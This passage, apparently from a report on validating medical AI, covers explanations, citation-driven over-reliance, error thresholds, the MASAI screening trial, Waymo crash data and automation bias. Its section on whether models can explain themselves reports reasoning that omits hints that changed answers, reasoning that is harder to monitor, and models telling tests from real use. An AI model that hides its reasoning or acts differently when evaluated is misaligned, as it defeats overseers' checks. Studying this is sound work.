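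Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding" because it gives users the false impression that they know how the system works. They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation. Marzyeh Ghassemi and her co-authors reached a similar conclusion in 2021. According to a summary on MIT News, they found that current techniques can describe broadly how a system works but give unreliable or superficial explanations of individual decisions. An engineer can use a broad description to look for general faults, but it is less useful to a doctor treating a particular patient.

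Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, answer that human experts' explanations do not reproduce what happened in their brains either, yet people still find them useful. They propose judging an explanation by whether it improves decisions. In one experiment they describe, radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI system's output came with a saliency map. With the map, they were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

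A larger experiment found no such protection. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave hospital clinicians in 13 American states short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians were randomly assigned to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Unaided, the clinicians made 73.0% of diagnoses correctly. Predictions from a normal model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points alone and 4.4 points with explanations. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points alone and 9.1 points with explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

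According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians could see this evidence of bias but mostly could not use it. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants do not read X-rays all day, which may be why they gained less than the radiologists did. An institution should therefore test an explanation with the staff who will use it, and include cases where the system is wrong.

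### A wrong answer with a convincing source

Systems built on language models often cite sources as another form of explanation. In the August 2026 preprint *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested what doctors do with these citations. Their system, CORA, searches a library of dermatology guidelines, a textbook and case reports. It searches up to two more times if the first search does not find enough evidence, then answers and cites the passages it used.

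On questions about cases published after the models' training ended, searching raised the accuracy of GPT-5 from 77.1% to 80.5% and that of Gemma 3, a much weaker model, from 37.5% to 60.2%. These figures cover only the 437 of 998 questions for which the search found enough evidence.

Forty-six physicians from 21 countries, all working in dermatology, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported it, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The study had no comparison group that thought again without CORA or consulted a textbook, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from CORA.

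The average conceals a large difference between cases in which the physician thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer and cases in which she saw no support:

| | Physician wrong at first, CORA right | Physician right at first, CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw a supporting source | 93 of 121 switched to the right answer (76.9%) | 8 of 23 kept the right answer (34.8%) |
| Saw no supporting source | 17 of 50 switched to the right answer (34.0%) | 23 of 25 kept the right answer (92.0%) |

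Physicians resisted wrong advice 92.0% of the time when no source seemed to support it, and 34.8% of the time when one did. These figures come from only 25 and 23 decisions respectively, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 79% to 100% and 17% to 53%. The researchers also did not randomise the citations. The physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, and one who already doubted her own answer may have been more likely both to see support and to switch to CORA's. To settle the matter, Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with sources that prove the answer, merely share its topic, or contradict it.

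Still, the physicians had good reason to follow CORA when they saw support for its answer, since it was right in 121 of the 144 such cases in the table, or 84%. By following it, they gained 93 right answers and lost 15. But the 23 cases where it was wrong looked much the same. A passage can concern the right disease and the right drug without establishing the answer, and a hurried reader may not notice. Where the physicians saw no support, they were arguably too sceptical, since CORA was right in 50 of those 75 cases and they accepted its answer in only 17 of the 50.

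For this part of the study, the team used Llama-4 Scout, an older model that a clinic could run on its own computers. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the study does not show whether physicians would catch a larger share of them.

### Can the model explain itself?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is easy to read and sometimes exposes a mistake. If a prescription-renewal system writes that it need not ask about recent appointments because the dispensing record is complete, a reviewer can see the problem at once. But the text may not describe how the model arrived at its answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints to questions and examined cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its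 reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

Newer models have replaced both, but the question remains open. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor. An institution can reject an answer when it sees a mistake in the reasoning, but finding no mistake is a much weaker reason to accept one.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the model's internal numbers represent, so that they don't have to rely on its own account of its reasoning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), another Anthropic team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network approximated the sum while another computed its last digit. But when the model was asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The researchers reported that their technique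 gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Methods may have improved since, but a hospital that handles thousands of renewals would need one that works quickly on nearly all of them.

Validation has become harder for such models too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, warn that models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use, so testing before release could miss dangerous capabilities. An X-ray classifier cannot do this, and London's argument applies to it with little change. Good laboratory results are less reassuring for a general-purpose model, so an institution has more reason to check a sample of real cases once it is in use.

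### What each person needs to know

A doctor using the system has to decide whether to rely on a particular answer, so she needs a signal of when to distrust it. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a system could flag a weak search, or show whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject. Hatherley and colleagues suggest making users commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's, to counter *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Committing first may help, but it was not enough in the CORA study, where physicians did so and still gave up 15 of 23 right answers when the wrong one seemed to have support.

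After an AI error causes harm, investigators need a record from which they can reconstruct what happened. Macrae (2019), in *Governing the safety of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, observes that investigators of medical accidents ask what information a clinician had, what constrained her, how well she was trained and who checked her work, rather than looking for the neural basis of her actions. They can ask similar questions about an opaque AI system if its makers have documented their design decisions, training and data, and if the system logs events as an aircraft's flight recorder does.

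She can also rerun the same version of the software with one input changed, which is impossible with a doctor. If the system refuses the renewal when the record shows that a doctor stopped the drug, she has found the cause without examining the model's internals. A post hoc explanation could mislead her by naming a factor that played no part. Babic and colleagues warn that such explanations can obscure an investigation, especially when a product combines several opaque components, each with its own approximate explanation.

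Someone who loses out from a decision needs reasons she can contest. The woman whose prescription renewal went wrong would not have been helped by a list of the model's internal numbers. If the app had shown her that it was renewing chlorthalidone because her dispensing record listed an active prescription, she could have answered that the hospital had stopped it.

Fairness can require more than this. Babic and colleagues oppose a general requirement for explanations, but they make an exception for a system that decides which patients get scarce dialysis machines. There they would use an interpretable model from the outset, even if it were somewhat less accurate, so that everyone knows the rules beforehand. *"Just" accuracy?* also argues that fair procedure requires explainability when AI allocates medical resources. A patient who loses her place to another can reasonably ask whether the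 rule was a proper one, and good average results do not show that it was.

### Legal rights to an explanation

European Union law gives people a right to some of these reasons. When a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles the person concerned to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant an explanation of the person's own case or only a general description of the system.

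The EU's Court of Justice largely settled this question in February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit insufficient. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much she may see.

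The ruling does not require every model to be interpretable, because a company can often run an opaque model again with different data and see how much the result changes. But an explanation drawn from an imitation of the model would be hard to reconcile with the words "actually applied" if it cited a factor the original never used.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation even when a decision is not fully automated, which will take practical effect once the Act's rules on high-risk systems apply. A person who believes a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the institution that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, in listed uses such as credit scoring, public benefits and emergency triage. It does not cover a diagnostic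 device that counts as high-risk solely because it is a medical product. A patient with a wrong diagnosis may therefore have a weaker claim to an explanation under the Act than someone refused a loan.

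## How much error is acceptable, and how can it be shown?

An institution that relies on testing has to decide what result would be good enough. Suppose a clinic's current process for renewing prescriptions leads to 10 serious errors per 100,000 renewals, a careful pharmacist with enough time would make 4, and an AI system makes 7. Whether the clinic should accept the system depends on the standard it applies.

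### Four standards

The system passes if it only has to be no worse than current practice, because patients would suffer fewer serious errors than they do now. This standard is weak if current practice is bad. The system fails if it has to be at least as good as a competent professional. Courts apply roughly this second standard to doctors accused of negligence, comparing them with a reasonably competent colleague. They do not excuse a mistake just because tired doctors often make it.

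An absolute ceiling does not depend on how well people do the same task. If the clinic allows at most 5 serious errors per 100,000 renewals, both the AI system and the present process fail, and the clinic may keep the present process, which is worse, simply because it is already in place. A fourth standard requires the clinic to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If the system could halve its errors by asking patients whether a doctor has changed their medicines, the clinic must add that question, even though the system already does better than the present process. The clinic may leave out a precaution that would cost millions and prevent one error in a decade.

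British safety law relies heavily on this last standard. Under a 1949 court ruling, an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, combines this standard with ceilings in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). As a guideline, it treats a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public exposed to a risk that someone else imposes. It regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable for both groups. Between these limits, people must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next step would be grossly disproportionate. The HSE did not write these figures for medical software, but for a patient who renews a prescription four times a year, a limit of 1 in 10,000 a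 year would equal one death per 40,000 renewals.

Regulators of large passenger aircraft use a much lower figure. Under European and American guidance, the average probability of a catastrophic failure, which normally means the loss of the aircraft and many deaths, must be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. No single fault may be able to cause such a failure, however unlikely that fault is. Although the one-in-a-billion limit is absolute, it was derived from the safety record of existing aircraft, as the European guidance, AMC 25.1309, explains. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per ten million hours. They then assumed, by their own account arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible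 catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

United Nations University's *Risks of AI Prediction Performance Should Be Measured* (2024) gives the example of a nurse who has no doctor available and uses an AI system to check an X-ray for a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lung. If 20 of 1,000 such patients have an embolism, a system that clears everybody is 98% accurate but misses all 20. A system that finds 18 of them and raises 48 false alarms is only 95% accurate, but a hospital should clearly prefer it. Missed embolisms and unnecessary scans therefore need separate limits.

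An average error rate can also hide that a system is worse than doctors for one group of patients. If doctors are wrong in 2% of cases in every group, and a new system is wrong in 1% of cases for 90% of patients but in 6% of cases for the other 10%, the overall error rate falls to 1.5% while the smaller group's rate triples. A clinic that sets an error limit for each group will notice this if it tests enough patients from the smaller group.

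Even if the error rate falls in every group, some people will suffer mistakes that a human would not have made. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases in which a clinician and a language model each make a diagnosis without seeing the other's. Only the clinician is wrong in 80 cases, only the model in 60, and both in 15. Replacing the clinician with the model would cut the number of errors from 95 to 75, but 60 patients would receive a wrong diagnosis that their clinician would have got right. Amoei and colleagues call this *substitution risk*. The replacement is worth making if all the errors are equally serious, but not if the model's 60 include several fatal ones and the clinician's 80 are mostly trivial. Amoei and colleagues therefore propose that each hospital set a separate, tighter limit for cases of serious harm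 before it sees the results.

### What does it cost to wait?

Withholding a useful system also harms people, though they rarely know it. Amoei and colleagues cite an estimate that 795,000 people in the United States die or become permanently disabled each year after a diagnostic error. David Newman-Toker and his co-authors, who published the estimate in *BMJ Quality & Safety*, started with the number of new cases of major vascular disease, infection and cancer, about 13.7 million a year, from hospital and cancer-registry data. They multiplied this by rates from earlier research on how often doctors misdiagnose these diseases and how often serious harm follows. This gave an average serious-harm rate of 4.4%, or about 600,000 people. They then scaled the total up to cover all other diseases. Their plausible range is 598,000 to 1,023,000, and more cautious assumptions gave 549,000.

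Estimates of error depend heavily on definitions and methods. *Framing diagnostic error* reports estimates ranging from 40,000 to 4 million diagnostic errors a year in the United States, whether harmful or not. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* describes a review of 347 hospital patients' records that found diagnostic errors in 52 cases, 5 of which led to major harm.

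The figure of 795,000 covers all of these harms, and any single product could prevent only some of them. If a system would prevent 1%, each month of delay would leave about 660 more people dead or disabled. But a system that caused more harm than it prevented would do so from its first month, and a hospital cannot tell from the estimate which kind of system it has been offered. The estimate is a good reason to test promising systems quickly, but not to use them untested.

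Some systems also improve with use. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) built a model for exploring policies on self-driving cars, including the trade-off between small short-term risks and larger gains later. Those later gains can justify accepting an imperfect system early, if its developer learns from its mistakes. This may still be unfair, because the people hurt in the first years may not be the ones who benefit afterwards.

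### The rule of three

Suppose that reviewers check a system's output in *n* cases and find no serious errors. The true rate of serious errors, *p*, may still be above zero. If the cases are independent of one another and representative of future ones, the probability of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3**

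For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, which gives the *rule of three*:

**95% upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean cases**

If 300 cases are all clean, they rule out error rates above about 1%, and 3,000 rule out rates above about 0.1%. Utah's pilot uses 250 reviewed cases as a threshold. If all of them were clean, they would rule out rates above about 1.2%. If the reviewers find one serious error, the bound rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of cases. Testers who always use this method will set the bound too low at most one time in twenty.

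Even a small upper bound on the error rate may allow a great deal of harm. A system that handles a million cases a year and makes a serious error in 0.1% of them makes about 1,000 such errors, yet it has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 test cases without one. To rule out rates above 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, reviewers need about 300,000 test cases without a serious error. A specialist who checked 100 cases every working day would take about 12 years.

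The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles. It assumes that the cases are independent too, but ten renewals for each of 300 patients may provide little more information than one renewal for each. If only 1% of the test cases involve patients with kidney failure, 3,000 clean cases include about 30 such cases, so the bound for these patients is about 10%. The overall bound will be wrong if the clinic later accepts many more of them.

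Software updates are harder to deal with, because the clean record belongs to the old version. Suppose a vendor replaces its model every three months and the clinic can review 1,000 cases in that time. However many years the clinic continues, its evidence on the current version will never rule out error rates below about 0.3%, unless it has grounds for counting cases from earlier versions. Running the new version on stored cases is easy and worth doing, but it will not reveal errors on kinds of case the clinic has never stored.

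### How far must a self-driving car drive?

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a single death to show that its rate was no higher. With 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, that would take 12.5 years. A real fleet would have some fatal crashes, and showing that it was better than human drivers would take much longer. The calculation also covered injuries and crashes, which are more common and therefore need fewer miles:

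| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, so its rate is at most the human one | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

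Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving alone before release. They added that the human death rate, the benchmark for comparison, changes over time. The American rate had been 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, so a car that matched it would have had a death rate almost 60% higher than that of human drivers in 2013. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, complained that Kalra and Paddock had ignored two aerospace papers that made the test-driving argument more than twenty years earlier. Aerospace engineers met the problem first because aviation's limit on failures is so strict. Demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion hours by the rule of three would take three billion flight hours, or about 340,000 years.

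Driverless taxis have since travelled far enough for researchers to answer some of the easier questions. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, compared cars operated by Waymo with human drivers in the same four cities from 2021 to 2024. Companies have to report very minor incidents that ordinary drivers would never mention, so the researchers read the descriptions and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than the roughly 200 expected at the human rate. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was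 small. The other companies did not publish their mileage, so nobody could calculate a rate for them.

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million miles. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death, or about 3 of these more serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The company says it still has not driven enough to compare deaths alone. It also combines all its software releases, because each has too few miles to assess separately, so the figures describe the fleet's history better than the current version.

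Driverless cars are often empty when they crash, which complicates the comparison with human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found nobody on board in about half of driverless crashes. Among the more severe crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those with a driverless car and 66% of those with a human driver. Excluding empty driverless cars raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off even in empty cars, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%. This is a strong answer, but it doesn't show the risk per passenger trip, since a taxi driving to its next customer adds miles without carrying anyone.

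The average driver is also a lenient benchmark. Kalra and Paddock noted that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If sober drivers cover nearly all the miles, their fatal crash rate is around 59% of the average, and a car that only matched the average would have about 1.7 times the fatal crash rate of a sober driver. Nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for them. Insurance claims are a partial substitute. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes research in which Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles, and 90% fewer than the newest ones, which have modern safety equipment. Some drivers of the newest vehicles are also drunk, so this comparison doesn't show how Waymo's cars compare with sober drivers.

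Reactions to the IIHS study differed over what standard driverless cars should meet. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's head complained that people had expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Streetsblog objected in *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) that being safer than human drivers is too little to ask when public transport is far safer than either. It added that crash counts leave out cars that block emergency vehicles, pass school buses or add to traffic. Waymo's record is good evidence that its cars crash less often than human drivers do in these cities, but the company could collect that evidence only by carrying passengers on public roads. Kalra and Paddock had predicted this when they called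 for pilot schemes and for rules that change as results come in.

### A trial that allowed for a slightly worse result

Hospitals can often randomise patients, which gives a cleaner comparison than matching crash records. The best example is the Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, but radiologists are scarce. The trial tested whether AI could save some of their time without missing more cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

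The researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the software scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Lund University says the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years.

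This was a *non-inferiority trial*, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin, in this case 20%. Women who had standard screening developed 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000, so the margin allowed for about 2.11, or roughly one more missed cancer for every 2,800 women. For AI-supported screening to pass, the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of its rate to the standard rate had to lie below 1.20, not just the estimate.

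The rate with AI was 1.55 per 1,000, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported screening narrowly passed, and would have failed if the margin had been 15%. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. AusDoc's headline presents the best estimate, a 12% reduction, as an established fact, but the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

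The margin also protects against the common mistake of treating "no significant difference" as proof that two methods are equally good. With a tenth as many women, the same rates would have given an interval from about 0.35 to 2.2. The difference would still not have been significant, but the data could not have ruled out twice as many missed cancers.

The other results favour AI. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, a difference that chance would not easily explain. That works out to about 338 cancers detected with AI and 262 without. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused illness, so finding them is a less certain benefit than preventing interval cancers. Femtech Insider, drawing on material from the software's maker, reports that AI-supported screening reduced the reading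 workload by 44%. That reduction is the main reason to accept a margin at all, since a health service with enough radiologists would have less need to risk missing more cancers.

MASAI tested radiologists working with one product in one country's screening programme. It started enrolling women in April 2021, and *The Lancet* published the final results in 2026, so a hospital that buys the software now may get a different version. Repeating the trial for each version would be slow, but comparing each version only with the last could let small declines add up. If each version is allowed to miss up to 20% more cancers than the one before, four replacements could double the rate of missed cancers (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). Later versions should therefore be tested against the original benchmark, or a better one if practice has improved.

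### Who should set the threshold?

Statisticians can work out how many women a trial needs for a 20% margin, but they have no special authority to decide that saving radiologists' time justifies one more missed cancer per 2,800 women. Developers know most about what their systems can do, but they profit from a lenient threshold. Waymo says that its crash comparison is not meant to establish what is safe enough, which the company decides before each release under its own safety framework, with independent analysis of the process. For serious harms, a public body that answers to the people at risk should set the minimum safety standard. Hospitals and other institutions can then set stricter standards where their patients are frailer or their staff have less time for checks.

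Those people differ in how much choice they have. A passenger chooses to ride in a driverless taxi, but a cyclist beside it has not chosen the risk, and the HSE's stricter limit for the public reflects a similar distinction. United Nations University calls for an open dialogue with users and the public about the risks of AI predictions, but does not describe how to hold one. One method is a citizens' jury, in which members of the public hear evidence and deliberate. In a study reported in 2021, van der Veer and colleagues had two such juries in England hear several days of evidence about AI. For medical uses, the jurors preferred an accurate system to one that provided explanations, but they did not have the same preference for recruitment and criminal justice.

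A jury could consider a margin such as MASAI's in the same way, if its members learn what the margin means in missed cancers and how the health service would use the time saved. The jury should include patients from groups on which the system has had little testing, because an average threshold protects them least. The institution should publish the threshold and the reasons for it before the trial begins, so that nobody can raise a margin from 15% to 20% after seeing an upper bound of 18%.

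## Can human reviewers catch the errors?

The radiologists in the MASAI trial used the software but made the final decisions themselves. Most hospitals and public agencies likewise plan to have a person check AI output. This *human review* can happen before an output takes effect, as when a physician approves each prescription renewal, or afterwards, as when she checks a sample of last month's renewals. Review beforehand can prevent harm, but only if the reviewer notices the errors and has the power to correct them.

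### Legal duties of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the hospital or agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not apply yet. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed them until December 2027 for systems in listed fields, such as credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, which include most AI medical devices.

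Article 22 of the GDPR, an older EU rule, already restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. The EU's data protection authorities expect a human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, so an agency cannot avoid the rule by having a clerk sign every output.

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks such rules can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight they require. An agency can then justify buying a flawed system by saying that a person will catch its mistakes. When a mistake gets through, the agency and the vendor can blame that person, who was never in a position to catch it. Green would require the agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and to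 submit that evidence to public review, before it adopts the system.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also worry about reviewers who are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. They are more hopeful than Green that good design can help, and they judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer and less severe. By that standard, having a reviewer sign every decision has no value unless it reduces harm. Most of the evidence on whether reviewers can do this comes from medicine.

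### What reviewers do with wrong advice

Doctors have worked with automatic readings of electrocardiograms for decades. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in medicine, describes a study of cases where the machine had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians caught most of the errors, but they accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

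The best-known experiment produced much worse results. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and his colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the product and chosen the ratings themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to Sánchez, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Part of each gap reflects the help that correct suggestions gave, so the experiment does not show how the radiologists would have done alone.

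An AI system can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% unaided but only 39% with the AI. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. People also defer to other people. In an earlier experiment led by Gaube, wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it supposedly came from an AI system or a human expert.

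Reviewers trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by its errors. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out a trial with physicians in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of instruction on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 14.0 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group with unaltered advice, and 18.3 points lower on listing the correct diagnosis first. These scores cover all six cases, so if the whole loss came from the three altered ones, it was about twice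 as large on those.

Training therefore did not fully protect these physicians from the AI's errors. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have done better alone.

When a doctor and an AI system give the same wrong answer, the doctor may have deferred to the system or made the mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) can partly distinguish these cases. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant followed every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them. With the suggestions, they listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations,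 compared with 62.3% without.

When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. The gap could be due to chance, and one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker. Eliminating automation bias would not have prevented the errors in the second group, because those doctors made them without seeing the suggestion.

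Reviewers can also give an AI system too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one measure, but its help did not improve their average accuracy because they discounted its advice too heavily. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment from the notes of physicians who had not. They regard this as compelling evidence that the physicians did not simply copy the chatbot. However, the notes would look the same if the physicians had ignored it, and then they would not have benefited when it was right.

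These experiments may not predict how often reviewers miss errors in practice. In most of them, the AI was wrong far more often than a commercial product would be, and no patient would suffer from a mistake. Rare errors can be harder to spot. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and his co-authors had volunteers look for a target in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If reviewing AI output works the same way, a more accurate model will leave fewer errors to catch, but the reviewer will miss a larger share of them.

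### Do people and AI systems do better together?

An institution may want its staff to do more than catch errors. The most ambitious aim that Gaube and colleagues describe is synergy, where a person and an AI system together do better than either alone. Early results for synergy with language models were poor. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

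In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) used the same cases and scoring but redesigned the collaboration. They set up a version of GPT-4 to produce its own analysis and comment on where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor's. They randomly assigned 70 American physicians either to see the AI's analysis before answering or to answer first and then see it. The AI-first group averaged 85% and the AI-second group 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-second group had averaged 75% before consulting the AI, using only conventional resources such as medical databases. Part of its gain may have come from taking a second look at each case.

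In the AI-second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctors consulted the AI and fell in 12. But doctors working with the AI did not score higher than the AI alone, which averaged 87%.

The trial also suggested that a doctor's answer can sway the AI. When the doctor answered first, the model received her answer along with the case, with instructions to analyse the case independently before considering her answer. In 48% of the sampled cases in this group, that analysis still contained all three of her diagnoses, compared with 3% in the AI-first group, where the model had not seen a doctor's answer. The sample had just 29 cases from each group, but the difference is too large to dismiss. A doctor who reads the model's agreement as confirmation may only be seeing her own opinion repeated. A hospital can avoid this by giving the model the case without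 her answer.

A 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues combined studies of clinicians working with language models. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, report that clinicians with this help did better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis, but that effects varied widely and the risk of bias, including the tendency to publish favourable results, was substantial. According to Amoei and colleagues, the same meta-analysis found that the teams did not reliably beat the better of their two members. Both findings can be true if, for example, doctors score 75% alone, their AI system 90% and the team 85%.

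*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier meta-analysis that found a similar pattern in many fields, based on 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, human-AI teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, although studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear effect either way. Teams usually beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI when it was the more accurate of the two.

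Simple arithmetic accounts for much of this pattern, because reviewers also overturn right outputs. A reviewer reduces the number of errors only if:

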